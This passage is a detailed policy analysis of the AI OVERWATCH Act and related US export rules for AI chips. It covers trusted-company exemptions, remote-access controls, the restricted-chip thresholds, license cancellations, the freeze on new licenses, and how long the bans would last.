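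An attestation is much weaker than an audit, because the company may simply declare that it has complied, whereas an auditor examines its records and sites. Commerce could choose either. It would have to collect public comments and write all these standards within 90 days of the bill becoming law, which leaves little time to design a demanding inspection system.

### Where would the exemption help?

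The exemption would now change very little for an American cloud company that wants to build in a close ally. BIS does not generally require a license to send AI chips to Japan, for example, so the bill would have no license requirement to remove for a company planning a data center there with 20,000 B200s.

When Mast introduced the bill, section 742.6 still contained a worldwide license requirement added by the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally rescind it until November 2026. The exemption would have protected trusted companies if BIS had decided to enforce the rule after all. Now that BIS has removed the worldwide requirement, the exemption has lost much of its value in allied countries.

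The November rule also added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to other countries. These requirements do not apply to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided the exporter meets reporting requirements. The bill's exemption would therefore reduce paperwork, at most, for most American cloud companies in those five countries.

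The exemption would make the biggest difference in the Gulf. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains, the November rule restored earlier license requirements for countries in Groups D:1 and D:4 as well as D:5. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are both in D:4, a group that BIS uses for missile technology controls. If the cloud company built its data center in Abu Dhabi instead of Japan, it would need a license today. As a trusted company under the Act, it would not need one, and it could rent computing time to Emirati hospitals, banks or ministries. If it sold the chips to an Emirati partner, the exemption would no longer cover them.

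The exemption covers even the most powerful chips. The bill bans licenses for restricted chips only when the buyer is from a country of concern, and it otherwise treats them as covered chips. A trusted company could therefore install chips in Abu Dhabi that no American company could sell to China.

### Is the exemption a good idea?

Supporters see the bill as a way to spread American AI without giving up the hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* argues that the United States could provide allies with AI as a service while American companies kept physical control of the chips. In an article posted by Senator Jim Banks (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee said the bill "accelerates American AI exports to allies and partners around the world".

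There is a good argument for exempting large American cloud companies. A foreign buyer that owns its chips can resell them, and the US government may not find out for months. A large American cloud company has much more to lose, because most of its chips and customers are in the United States, where the government can fine it or take away its trusted status. The exemption would also give BIS's licensing staff more time for riskier applications.

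But the same Tom's Hardware article overstates how freely chipmakers can sell now, describing sales to every country outside the countries of concern as unrestricted. If that were true, the exemption would have no license requirements to remove. The exemption would mainly affect exports to places where the US government currently wants to review a shipment before it leaves, and giving up that review is riskiest there.

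The exemption also does more to protect the chips than to control their use. A Chinese company can train a model on chips that it does not own and that are in another country. The security and know-your-customer standards could address this, but the bill leaves their details to Commerce. The bill also does not specify how Commerce would withdraw a company's trusted status.

The conditions would favor some American companies over others. Microsoft or Amazon can easily keep most of its computing power in the United States, but a young cloud company that builds mainly in Europe or the Gulf cannot. Companies from allied countries would be left out at first, since the bill only tells BIS to "consider options" for extending the exemption to them. Some foreign governments want to own the computers their AI depends on rather than rent American ones, and they might buy from Huawei instead.

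The exemption looks defensible if Commerce requires real audits and strict customer checks. If Commerce requires only annual attestations, the exemption would in effect remove the license requirement and rely on trusting the company.

### Renting chips in a foreign data center

A company that rents a chip sends its data and instructions over the internet and gets the results back, while the chip stays where it is. BIS has therefore long treated cloud computing as a service, not as an export of the computer.

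The bill's buyer test has a gap. An exporter needs a license to sell 1,000 H200s to the Beijing company's Malaysian subsidiary. But if an independent Malaysian company buys the chips and rents them all to the Beijing company, the buyer is Malaysian and the bill requires no license for the sale or the rental, even though the Beijing company could train the same model on those chips.

None of the three texts would close the gap. The December text mentions remote access only in the security standards for trusted companies and in the topics for a national security strategy that Commerce must send to Congress. The Senate bill and the June amendment still require the strategy to cover "access" by countries of concern but omit the earlier words "physical and remote", so only their security standards mention remote access explicitly. The new know-your-customer condition helps, but it also applies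 only to trusted companies.

The Senate defense-bill text goes a little further. Before approving a license for less advanced AI chips, Commerce would have to certify that the export will not "facilitate remote access by unauthorized parties", according to Senator Jim Banks. The H200 rule published in the Federal Register has a similar condition, requiring Chinese buyers to screen their own customers. Both conditions address buyers in China that let unauthorized users access their chips, but they don't stop a Malaysian company from renting chips to a Chinese one, because the bill would not require a license to sell the chips to the Malaysian company.

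### How BIS now controls remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed the problem itself in November 2026, with the same rule that added the five new countries. The rule aimed to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

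The rule controls the chips that the data center uses, but does not treat rental as an export. Under a new section, 744.24, an exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies from Macau or D:5 countries. This applies regardless of where the data center is or who owns it.

The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster. Each H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold, or 334 B200s. A company cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips between sites that work as one system, because BIS adds up the TPP of linked data centers.

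The rule also covers chips that are already abroad, because a change of use counts as an in-country transfer. A Malaysian data center that starts with local customers and later rents 1,000 H200s to a Chinese company therefore needs a license for the change. Data centers that provided this much computing power to such companies before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. BIS reviews applications case by case.

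The AI OVERWATCH Act makes an exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. TikTok's recommendation system would probably qualify, but training a general-purpose chatbot would not.

The table compares the bill's license requirement with BIS's rules in December 2026. Each deal involves 1,000 H200s, and none of the companies is on a blacklist.

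| Deal | License under the bill? | License under BIS's rules? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Chinese company buys chips for Shanghai | Yes | Yes |
| Its Malaysian subsidiary buys them for Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| A Malaysian company buys them for its own use in Malaysia | No | Yes |
| A Malaysian company buys them to rent to a Chinese AI company | No | Yes |
| A US cloud company installs them in Malaysia for local customers | No | No, if the exporter meets the reporting rules |
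| A US cloud company installs them in the UAE for local customers | No | Yes, but the trusted-person exemption would remove it |
| A US cloud company installs them in Japan to rent to a Chinese AI company | No | Yes |

In the last case, trusted status would not help the cloud company. The exemption covers only sections 742.6 and 744.23, and BIS created the remote-access rule, section 744.24, after the June amendment. If the negotiators want trusted companies to follow that rule, they should not add it to the exemption, because doing so would let those companies rent large numbers of chips to Chinese customers without a license.

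The bill would not give Congress a say over these rentals either, because it requires notice only for exports to a buyer from a country of concern. If BIS licensed a Malaysian company to provide 1,000 H200s to a Chinese AI company, the license would go to a Malaysian buyer, so on a natural reading BIS would not have to notify Congress.

### The Remote Access Security Act

A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683 in the House and S. 3519 in the Senate), deals with rental directly. It would clarify that ECRA's controls also apply to remote access, according to MyChesCo's *Senators Target Cloud Loophole as AI and Chip Security Risks Mount*.

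Senator Dave McCormick (2025), a Pennsylvania Republican who sponsors the Senate version with Oregon Democrat Ron Wyden, says it covers people and companies from China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea. It does not cover Cuba. Remote access means their use of items on the Commerce Control List through cloud services. If a Chinese company wanted to rent a cluster of advanced chips in an overseas data center, the Commerce Department could require a license after determining that the access posed a national security risk.

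The Remote Access Security Act would allow Commerce to restrict cloud rentals but would not require it to. The AI OVERWATCH Act, by contrast, would require a license for every sale that meets its buyer test.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in early 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026), dated 20 February, urged Senate leaders to pass it too. In June, a coalition letter described by FDD Action (2026) asked Congress to include both this bill and the AI OVERWATCH Act in the NDAA, and listed them as separate measures.

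The November rule does much of what the bill's sponsors wanted, but BIS can withdraw it as easily as it withdrew earlier rules. The rule also makes claims about whether past rentals to Chinese companies were legal, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". Explicit authority from Congress would give future controls a clearer legal basis. A statute could also cover chips inside the United States. Section 744.24 applies only to an export, a reexport or a transfer abroad, so it does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia.

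It is uncertain how much of this the defense bill will include. On 4 December 2026, Faisal reported that the AI OVERWATCH Act also targets Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centers, with language backed by McCormick. The summary that Senator Jim Banks published in July lists only the certification about unauthorized parties. Negotiators may have added a provision from McCormick's own bill since then, or the article may describe the certification too broadly. The article names three chip bills in the package: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. It does not include the Remote Access Security Act among them.

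## Which chips could not be sold at all?

The December text required a license for covered chips but had no class of chips for which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would always have to deny one. The January substitute added a higher tier of "restricted integrated circuits" and ordered BIS to deny every license to sell them to a buyer from a country of concern.

Hill Heat's *Markup of H.R. 4368, to authorize the Caribbean Basin Security Initiative* (2026) lists H.R. 6875 with the letters ANS, for "amendment in the nature of a substitute", a new text that replaces the whole bill. An amendment barring sales of the chips for two years seems to have won votes. Committee Democrats, including ranking member Gregory Meeks, supported the bill after that change, according to *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026), an article posted by the office of Representative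 Sydney Kamlager-Dove, one of those Democrats.

### The definition

The Senate bill and the June amendment define a restricted chip in the same words. It must be a covered chip and meet at least one of these conditions:

- Its total processing performance (TPP) is 21,000 or more.
- Its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance density is 21 or more.
- It first went on the market after 1 January 2026 and meets any of the three processing tests for covered chips: a TPP of 4,800, a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

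Khawam writes that the January substitute has the same structure. He gives no figures for the higher limits, but says they would cover chips more powerful than the H200.

The exclusions for ordinary processors and for chips not meant for data centers also apply to this tier. A product that contains a restricted chip is restricted too, but the cutoff date applies to the chip, not the product. If Dell launched a new server in 2027 with H200s inside, the server would not be restricted, because the H200 was on the market before 2026.

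### Where the "Blackwell ban" comes from

Press reports and supporters often describe this tier as a ban on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Faisal and FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, both write of "Blackwell-class" processors. Neither the Senate bill nor the June amendment mentions Nvidia or Blackwell. The ban on Blackwell follows from the numerical limits, which are not much higher than needed to keep the two chips that Trump cleared for China in December 2025 out of this tier.

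The B200's TPP of 36,000 is 71 percent above the limit. The H200's TPP of 15,832 is about a quarter below it, and its density of 19.4 is also below the density limit. AMD's MI325X falls outside the ban too, but its TPP of 20,919 is only 81 points, or 0.4 percent, under the limit. Its density is about 9, far below the density limit, because its twelve logic dies have a total area of roughly 2,400 square millimeters.

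"Blackwell ban" is an imprecise description. The ban would also apply to AMD's MI355X, a 2025 chip with a TPP of at least 40,000, and to Rubin, Nvidia's generation after Blackwell. It would not cover some Blackwell chips, such as the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, which Nvidia sells for workstations and servers. That chip's dense 4-bit speed is about 2,000 TFLOPS, so it has a TPP of about 8,000 and a density of about 11. It went on sale in 2025, so BIS could still license it after notifying Congress.

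### A cut-down Blackwell chip

The B200 consists of two large dies side by side, so one way to make a weaker version is to sell a single die. Half a B200 would have a TPP of 18,000, which is below 21,000, but it would probably still be too dense, because halving both performance and area leaves the density unchanged. Each die measures about 800 square millimeters, for a density of 22.5. That area is an estimate, but any die up to 857 square millimeters would reach the density limit of 21, and current chipmaking machines can print a die of at most 858.

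In 2025, Nvidia was reportedly developing a single-die chip for China, the B30A, based on the newer B300. The B300 is about 50 percent faster than the B200 at 4 bits, so half a B300 would have a TPP of about 27,000, which would also exceed that limit.

Nvidia could instead keep both dies and slow them down, much as it did to turn the H100 into the H20. At 58 percent of its normal speed, a B200 would have a TPP of about 20,900 and a density of 13, within both limits. Whether it could be sold would then depend on the cutoff date, since the slower version would be a new product with a TPP far above 4,800. To get the B200 out of the restricted tier, Nvidia would have to slow it to about 7 percent of full speed.

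The table applies the definition to these chips and to two hypothetical ones discussed below.

| Chip | TPP | Density | On the market before 2026? | Tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Yes | Covered |
| MI325X | 20,919 | About 9 | Yes | Covered |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | About 8,000 | About 11 | Yes | Covered |
| B200 | 36,000 | About 22.5 | Yes | Restricted |
| Half a B200 | 18,000 | About 22.5 | No | Restricted |
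| B200 at 58 percent speed | About 20,900 | About 13 | No | Restricted |
| 2027 chip with the L4's performance | 1,940 | 6.6 | No | Restricted |
| 2027 chip with the H20's performance | 2,368 | 2.9 | No | Covered |

### Does the limit match the H200 rule?

The bill would ban chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, and the H200 rule offers case-by-case review to chips below that same number. BIS published the rule six days before the committee vote, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) states that the bill codifies security requirements from it, so the drafters probably took the number from BIS.

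Besides TPP, BIS limits memory bandwidth to 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s), while the bill limits density. Half a B200 would have half the memory bandwidth, or 4,000 GB/s, so it would be within both of BIS's limits, but the bill would exclude it on performance.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has other ways to keep such a chip out of China. The summary of its rule limits the easier policy of case-by-case review to chips already on sale in the United States, although the regulatory text does not repeat that condition. The rule also caps exports at 50 percent of US sales, so a chip made only for China would have an allowance of zero. But if Nvidia also sold the half B200 to American customers, it could argue that the chip qualified for case-by-case review, an argument the bill would rule out.

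BIS's memory limit can also make the H200 rule stricter than the bill. A 2025 chip with a TPP of 20,000, a density of 15 and 7,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth would face a presumption of denial under the rule, but the bill would not restrict it.

The Senate defense-bill text might ban a different set of chips. Senator Jim Banks says it would codify the controls "contained in the H200 rule" and extend the ban on the most advanced chips for 18 months. His summary gives no thresholds or cutoff date. If the negotiators copy BIS's two limits but leave out the AI OVERWATCH Act's density limit and cutoff date, the B200 would still be banned, but a chip equivalent to half a B200 might not be.

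### Why does the launch date matter?

Without the cutoff date, Nvidia could launch a chip in 2027 with a TPP of 20,900 and a density of 20.9. It would be about a third faster than the H200, could have much better memory, and would not be restricted. Nvidia also designed the H20 to stay just under the export limits.

Because of the cutoff, chipmakers would gain nothing by keeping a new chip's TPP just under 21,000. A new chip would avoid the ban only if its TPP were below 4,800, and a chip near that limit would also need a very low density. China could buy the H200 and other chips from before 2026 if BIS licensed them, but not their successors. The gap between the best American chips and the best ones China could legally buy would therefore widen with each generation.

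The cutoff applies only to chips that meet a processing test, regardless of their memory, so Khawam goes too far in concluding that "future chips cannot be designed around the rules." The H20 meets none of the processing tests. If Nvidia launched a chip in 2027 with the H20's TPP and density but twice its memory bandwidth, the chip would be covered but not restricted, and BIS could license it after notifying Congress. Such a chip could be very good at running AI models, and Khawam gives that kind of chip as the reason for the provision.

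The act would, however, ban some weak chips. Nvidia's L4, a small server card from 2023, has a TPP of about 1,940 and a density of 6.6. It is a covered chip, so BIS could license it. If Nvidia launched a new card with the same performance in 2027, BIS would have to refuse every license for it, but could still approve the H200, which has eight times the TPP.

The density tests would restrict almost any new data-center AI chip made in an advanced factory, unless it was tiny or its designer deliberately made it inefficient. At the H200's density, a chip reaches a TPP of 1,600 with only 82 square millimeters of silicon, about a tenth of the H200's area.

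Huawei's Ascend 910C already has a TPP of more than 12,000, so banning sales of a new card with a TPP of 2,000 would not deny China any technology it lacks. A ban on weak chips could still reduce the number of chips available in China, because the country's factories cannot meet demand. Nvidia's and AMD's losses would grow over time. Khawam estimates that the ban would close off a market worth tens of billions of dollars as new generations of chips launch.

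It is also unclear when a chip is "first marketed for sale." If a company announces a chip in December 2025 and delivers the first units in March 2026, the wording suggests that the December date counts, at least if customers could already place orders then. The date is harder to determine for revised products. For example, Nvidia could raise the H200's speed in 2027, keep the name, and claim that the chip had been on the market for years.

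BIS could solve this problem by identifying chips as it already does for its export cap. Its rule for the cap identifies a product by its TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power consumption, and requires exporters to explain any changes in specifications since launch. Under this approach, a faster H200 would count as a new chip.

### No license and no waiver

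An exporter that wanted to sell a restricted chip, such as the B200, to a buyer in Shanghai would need a license, and BIS would have to deny it regardless of how the buyer planned to use the chips or what security it offered. Because BIS could not propose the sale, it would not notify Congress.

This would go further than codifying Trump's existing prohibition, which is how FDD Action describes it. BIS now presumes denial for B200 sales to China, but it could drop that policy, as it did for the H200. The bill would remove that choice with the words "shall deny all licenses". To offer Blackwell chips in a trade deal, a president would need Congress to change the law or would have to wait until BIS gained the power to adjust the thresholds.

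When BIS proposes to license a covered chip, the sale can go ahead unless Congress acts within the review period, but sales of restricted chips stay illegal unless Congress allows them.

The ban on the restricted tier also has no waiver for emergencies or national security. The Arms Export Control Act, on which Mast modeled the bill's review process, lets the president skip congressional review of an arms sale by certifying that an emergency requires it. Even its ban on selling weapons to state sponsors of terrorism has an exception for transactions that the president considers essential to national security.

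Khawam finds the lack of an emergency waiver defensible. Arms sales go to allies as well as rivals, and an ally under attack may need weapons within days. But he can think of no plausible emergency that would require sending advanced AI chips to China, Russia or Iran, so he believes a waiver would serve only to avoid oversight. There is some evidence for that worry from 2019, when the first Trump administration used its emergency power to bypass congressional review of arms sales to Saudi Arabia, and members of both parties threatened to abolish that power.

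### Should the ban be fixed in law?

Khawam supports congressional oversight but would prefer case-by-case review of sales of the most powerful chips to a ban. He argues that a ban reflects the threats and politics at the time Congress passes it. If the technology changes, the ban can stay in force simply because laws are hard to repeal. He thinks the arms-sales law has lasted 50 years partly because it sets out a process and leaves the outcome of each sale open.

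Under his alternative, BIS would notify Congress before licensing a B200, as it would for an H200, and there would still be no emergency waiver. The administration would also consult the committees informally before giving formal notice. If they objected, it could drop the sale without a public fight or diplomatic embarrassment. He believes a flat ban signals distrust of the administration and makes it more likely to resist.

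One objection is that review is too weak, because Congress would have to pass a joint resolution to stop a sale, and the president who wanted the sale could veto it. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. Khawam concedes that his informal consultations depend on the administration accepting oversight as legitimate, and that the bill's drafters probably concluded they could not count on that. Their conclusion seems reasonable, since the administration had changed course on both the H20 and the H200 in 2025.

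Khawam cites Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who wants a much wider ban covering all AI chip sales to China, including sales of the H200. McGuire argues that the US government cannot allow these sales and also enforce conditions that protect national security.

In 1998, Congress responded to technology transfers to China by classifying commercial satellites as defense articles and moving control over them from the Commerce Department to the State Department. Khawam cites this precedent to show that Congress can overrule the executive branch on exports, but what happened next also supports his worry about inertia. American manufacturers complained for years that the law reduced their sales to friendly countries, and Congress did not let the president move satellites back to Commerce's list until January 2013. It still kept a ban on exporting them to China, though with a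 waiver.

The satellite law did most of its unintended damage to sales in countries it did not target. The AI chip ban would apply only to buyers from countries of concern, which weakens Khawam's objection for chips like the B200. For those chips, a mistaken approval could be impossible to undo, while a mistaken refusal would mainly cost revenue. The 18-month limit in the Senate defense-bill text would weaken the objection further, because Congress would have to renew the ban to keep it in force.

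The objection is much stronger for new but weak chips. A TPP of 1,600 was already low in 2026, and it will fall further behind newer chips each year. Congress could keep the outright ban for chips above the higher limits and require only notice and review for a new card like the L4. But it would then need another way to stop chips designed to fall just under a TPP of 21,000, such as a lower TPP limit for new products that small cards would still fall below.

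## How long would the bans last, and what would happen to licenses already issued?

In the Senate bill and the June amendment, the ban on selling restricted chips to buyers from countries of concern has no end date, so every license for such sales would be denied until Congress repealed the ban. The "two-year ban" that journalists have often described comes from a separate provision, which would stop BIS from changing the performance thresholds for 24 months.

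Those 24 months would start when the Commerce Department sent Congress a report called the American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy, not when the bill became law. Delivering the report would also end a freeze on new licenses for less powerful chips, such as the H200. Neither text sets a deadline for the report, so Commerce would control much of the bill's timing.

### Where the "two-year ban" comes from

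The description of the ban as lasting two years dates from the January 2026 committee vote, when an article posted by Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's office said an amendment would prohibit sales for that long.

Khawam writes that under the text the committee approved that day, Commerce could not change the thresholds until 24 months after it submitted the strategy. He mentions no expiry date for the ban, so the January substitute seems to work like the two later texts, and "two years" is probably shorthand for the restriction on changing the thresholds.

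If the ban itself expired after 24 months, BIS could then propose to license B200s for a buyer in Shanghai. Under these texts, BIS would still have to deny the license unless it first raised the thresholds, so the ban would continue indefinitely if no administration raised them.

The lock would also stop BIS from making the bill's thresholds stricter, but BIS could still tighten controls in two ways. It could refuse any license under its existing powers, and it could add chips to 3A090, its control-list entry for AI chips, which the bill covers automatically. The lock would therefore mainly constrain an administration that wanted to allow more chip sales.

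The lock in the December text lasted 18 months and applied only to covered chips, because that version had no restricted class. The committee lengthened the lock and made the thresholds harder to change afterward.

### How could Commerce change the thresholds?

Once the 24 months were over, BIS could change the thresholds of either class by publishing a notice in the Federal Register. Congress would not have to vote, but the change would have to meet these conditions:

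- It poses "no adverse impact on the national security of the United States".
- At least 30 days before it takes effect, the Secretary of Commerce consults the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee and sends them an updated strategy.
- The Operating Committee for Export Policy approves it by majority vote. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments sit on this committee, which normally settles disagreements over license applications.

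The December text required only the committee's vote.

To allow sales of the B200, BIS would have to raise the TPP limit for restricted chips from 21,000 to more than 36,000 and the performance density limit from 21 to more than about 22.5. The B200 would then be an ordinary covered chip, which BIS could license after notifying Congress.

Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, would need a bigger change, because BIS would also have to raise the lower limits that apply to chips launched after 1 January 2026. BIS probably could not move the cutoff date, since a date is unlikely to count as a "technical parameter".

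The national security condition looks very strict. It does not allow harm to be weighed against benefits such as revenue for American chipmakers, and almost any increase in China's computing power could do some harm. But neither text specifies who decides whether a change meets the condition, and under ECRA, courts cannot review most BIS decisions.

The other conditions would not stop a determined president either. The committees in Congress must be consulted but have no veto, and everyone on the Operating Committee works for the administration. The vote would mainly help the Defense or Energy Department when it disagreed with Commerce on a matter the White House had not already decided. For supporters of the ban, the 24-month lock is much stronger protection than the conditions that follow it.

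### What do the 18 months in the Senate's defense bill mean?

The Senate defense-bill text sets an 18-month period, but its sponsor and the press have described it differently. Senator Jim Banks wrote in July 2026 that the measure affirms Trump's policy of prohibiting exports of the most advanced chips and "extends it for 18 months". *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news article his office reposted a day later, reported that the new version would shorten the ban on Blackwell-class chips from two years to 18 months. In December, Faisal wrote of a ban lasting "at least 18 months".

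The ban could expire after 18 months unless Congress renewed it, and BIS would then again decide whether to license the chips. Or the 18 months could be a shorter period during which BIS could not change the thresholds, and the ban would continue after that until BIS changed them.

The public descriptions do not make clear whether the 18 months are a lock or end with the ban expiring, or whether the period would start when the bill became law or when Commerce delivered the strategy. Banks' wording suggests an expiry date, but the reposted article compares the 18 months with the earlier "two years", which were a lock, and "at least" also fits a lock better. People had already been calling a 24-month lock a two-year ban, so Banks' office may have simplified the new version in the same way.

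The wording of the final NDAA should make clear what the 18-month period limits. If it appears in the order to deny licenses, the ban would end after 18 months. If it appears in the paragraph that lets BIS change the thresholds, BIS would have to wait 18 months before changing them.

### What would happen to existing licenses?

The December text, the Senate bill and the June amendment would each cancel existing licenses for covered chips if the buyer meets the bill's buyer test. The licenses would end the day the bill became law. According to Khawam, the January substitute has the same provision.

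The H200 licenses for Alibaba, Tencent and the other approved Chinese buyers would end, as would any for the weaker H20, which is also covered. An American carmaker would also lose any license to send H200s to its own data center in Shanghai. A license that let a Malaysian company rent chips to Chinese customers would probably remain valid, because the buyer is Malaysian.

Without this provision, BIS could avoid many of the bill's requirements by approving large sales just before the bill took effect. BIS licenses usually last four years, so one issued in December 2026 could allow shipments until December 2030 without any notice to Congress.

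None of the texts gives companies that relied on a license a grace period, compensation or an exception for chips in transit. A chipmaker could build H200s for a Chinese customer, pay the 25 percent duty to bring them through the United States for testing, and then lose the right to deliver them. But in early December 2026 the immediate cost to Nvidia would have been small, because it had already stopped shipping H200s to China.

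Ending a license would not bring back chips that buyers already had, and it might loosen control over them. The H200 rule requires promises about who will use the chips, including remotely, but none of the texts specifies whether license conditions would still bind a buyer after the license ended. Adding a sentence that preserves those conditions would remove the doubt.

The roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would be another difficult case. The bill treats Hong Kong as part of China, so moving them to the mainland would need a new license only if it counted as an in-country transfer, meaning a change in the chips' user or use. If Tencent already owned some of them, it could probably move them to its own data center in Shenzhen without one. If a distributor still owned them, BIS could argue that handing them to Tencent was a transfer, and Tencent could reply that it had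 always been the intended user.

Banks' summary of the Senate defense-bill text mentions neither the cancellation of licenses nor the freeze on new ones. The negotiators may have dropped both provisions, since Banks presents that version as codifying the H200 rule, and canceling every license issued under the rule would fit poorly with codifying it. The summary is a short press release, though, and may have left the provisions out for brevity.

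### The freeze on new licenses

After canceling the old licenses, the bill would require BIS to deny every application to sell covered chips to these buyers until 14 days after Commerce delivered the strategy. During that time, the H200 would be as unavailable to Chinese buyers as the B200.

The Senate bill and the June amendment also require BIS to deny each application within one business day of receiving it. The December text lacked this rule, so BIS could have held applications during the freeze and approved them soon after it ended. BIS might also have notified Congress of the planned sales during the freeze, so that the waiting period ran before the freeze ended.

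The one-day rule prevents this. BIS has to send Congress a copy of the application with the proposed license, and it would have no pending application to send during the freeze. The notice period could not begin until the exporter applied again after the freeze ended.

### What must the strategy contain?

In the Senate bill and the June amendment, the Secretary of Commerce would write the strategy with the Secretaries of Defense, Energy and State and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, in coordination with the Director of National Intelligence. It would have to include:

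- a plan, involving the whole government, to win the AI race;
- the consequences for US security and the economy if China won it;
- the effect on the race of giving countries of concern access to chips, chipmaking equipment and components from the United States and its allies;
- recommended changes to US policy;
- an assessment of what chip exports would do for those countries' military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber capabilities;
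- an assessment of China's AI chip production in fiscal years 2026 and 2027.

For the last item, Commerce would have to determine whether China would slow or stop its efforts to make its own AI chips if it could buy American ones. It would also have to compare Chinese production with that of the United States and its allies, and estimate, with numbers if feasible, how capable the AI of countries of concern would be if they had only chips they made themselves with their own equipment.

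These questions are central to the dispute over the H200. If Commerce found that China would keep building up its own chip industry either way, David Sacks' argument that a ban helps Huawei would be much weaker. But the findings would have no consequences under the bill. Commerce could conclude that the sales help China's military and still start approving licenses after the freeze, as long as it could make the certifications required for each sale.

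The December text called the report a "national security strategy" and required less of it, leaving out the plan to win the AI race and the policy recommendations. But it assigned the assessment of China's chip production to the Director of National Intelligence. In the later texts, Commerce writes that assessment as part of the report, and the Director only has to coordinate. Commerce would be judging the effects of its own licensing policy, so the December arrangement seems more likely to produce an independent assessment.

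The later texts also no longer list the Treasury Department and the US Trade Representative as authors. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November 2026 that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

Congress would not have to approve the strategy. The freeze would end 14 days after "submission", and the texts set no minimum length or standard of evidence. Commerce could start the waiting periods with a short document containing little evidence, as long as it addressed each topic. Committee members could complain that the strategy was incomplete, but the bill gives them no way to send it back.

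### What if Commerce never delivers it?

If Commerce never delivered the strategy, the freeze would become a permanent ban on selling China AI chips above the bill's lower limits. BIS would have to keep denying licenses for all covered chips, including the H200, and the 24-month countdown on the threshold lock would never start.

The drafters may have left out the deadline deliberately, since they set deadlines elsewhere. The bill gives Commerce 90 days to write its rules for trusted companies, and the June amendment gives the Defense Department 180 days for a separate report on how China's military uses AI. Agencies often send reports to Congress late without consequences. Here, a delay would block chip sales that the Trump administration had chosen to allow, which gives the administration a better reason to finish than a statutory deadline would.

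That pressure works only on an administration that wants to allow sales. A president who opposed all AI chip sales to China could keep the freeze in place by withholding the strategy, without having to justify refusing any particular license. Members of Congress who want a total ban would have no reason to demand the strategy either. Even an administration that favors sales loses little by waiting while Nvidia is not shipping H200s to China anyway.

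Commerce could also prepare the strategy in advance and submit it on the day the bill becomes law, since none of the texts prevents this. The freeze would then last only two weeks.

Congress could address this by setting a deadline for the strategy and ending the freeze on a fixed date if Commerce missed it, but an administration could then ignore the strategy and resume sales. The current wording gives Congress more leverage, but it could also keep H200-class chips banned indefinitely without Congress ever voting for a permanent ban.

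### A timeline

The following example applies the Senate bill and the June amendment, assuming that the bill becomes law on 31 December 2026 and that Commerce takes six months to write the strategy.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | The bill becomes law. Existing licenses end, and the freeze and the ban on restricted chips begin. |
| 1 July 2027 | Commerce delivers the strategy. |
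| 15 July 2027 | The freeze ends, and exporters can apply for licenses for covered chips. |
| 13 September 2027 | BIS can issue the first license. |
| 20 January 2029 | Trump's term ends. |
| 1 July 2029 | BIS can start changing the thresholds. |

The first license comes so late because the usual 30-day wait after notice to Congress becomes 60 days in summer. The September 13 date is optimistic because it assumes that an exporter applies on July 15 and that BIS reviews the application, prepares all the certifications and notifies Congress the same day.

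A small change in the strategy's delivery date could shift the first license by weeks. If Commerce delivered the strategy on 25 June instead, the freeze would end on 9 July, one day before the summer rule starts to apply. BIS could issue the first license on 8 August, five weeks earlier.

Khawam wrote in March 2026 that the bill "would run out the clock on most of the second Trump administration". If the bill became law at the end of 2026, it would probably use up all the remaining time. Even if Commerce delivered the strategy on 31 December 2026, the lock would last until 31 December 2028. BIS could raise the thresholds that day, but if it then notified Congress of a B200 sale, the 30-day wait would end on 30 January 2029, ten days after Trump left office. Unless Commerce could send the notice while the ban still applied, or Congress changed the law, the next president would make the first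 decision on selling Blackwell chips to China.

The Senate's 18-month period could lead to a different result. The table shows when the ban would expire or the lock would end under each rule, again assuming the bill became law on 31 December 2026.

| Rule | Strategy delivered on 31 December 2026 | Strategy delivered on 1 July 2027 | Strategy never delivered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 months from the strategy | 31 December 2028 | 1 July 2029 | Never |
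| 18 months from the strategy | 30 June 2028 | 1 January 2029 | Never |
| 18 months from enactment | 30 June 2028 | 30 June 2028 | 30 June 2028 |

If the 18 months started with the strategy and it was delivered in July 2027, Trump would have only 19 days left in his term when they ended, too few to notify Congress of a sale and wait 30 days. If they started at enactment, he would have almost seven months to try to approve Blackwell sales.

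## What would Commerce have to certify before approving a sale?

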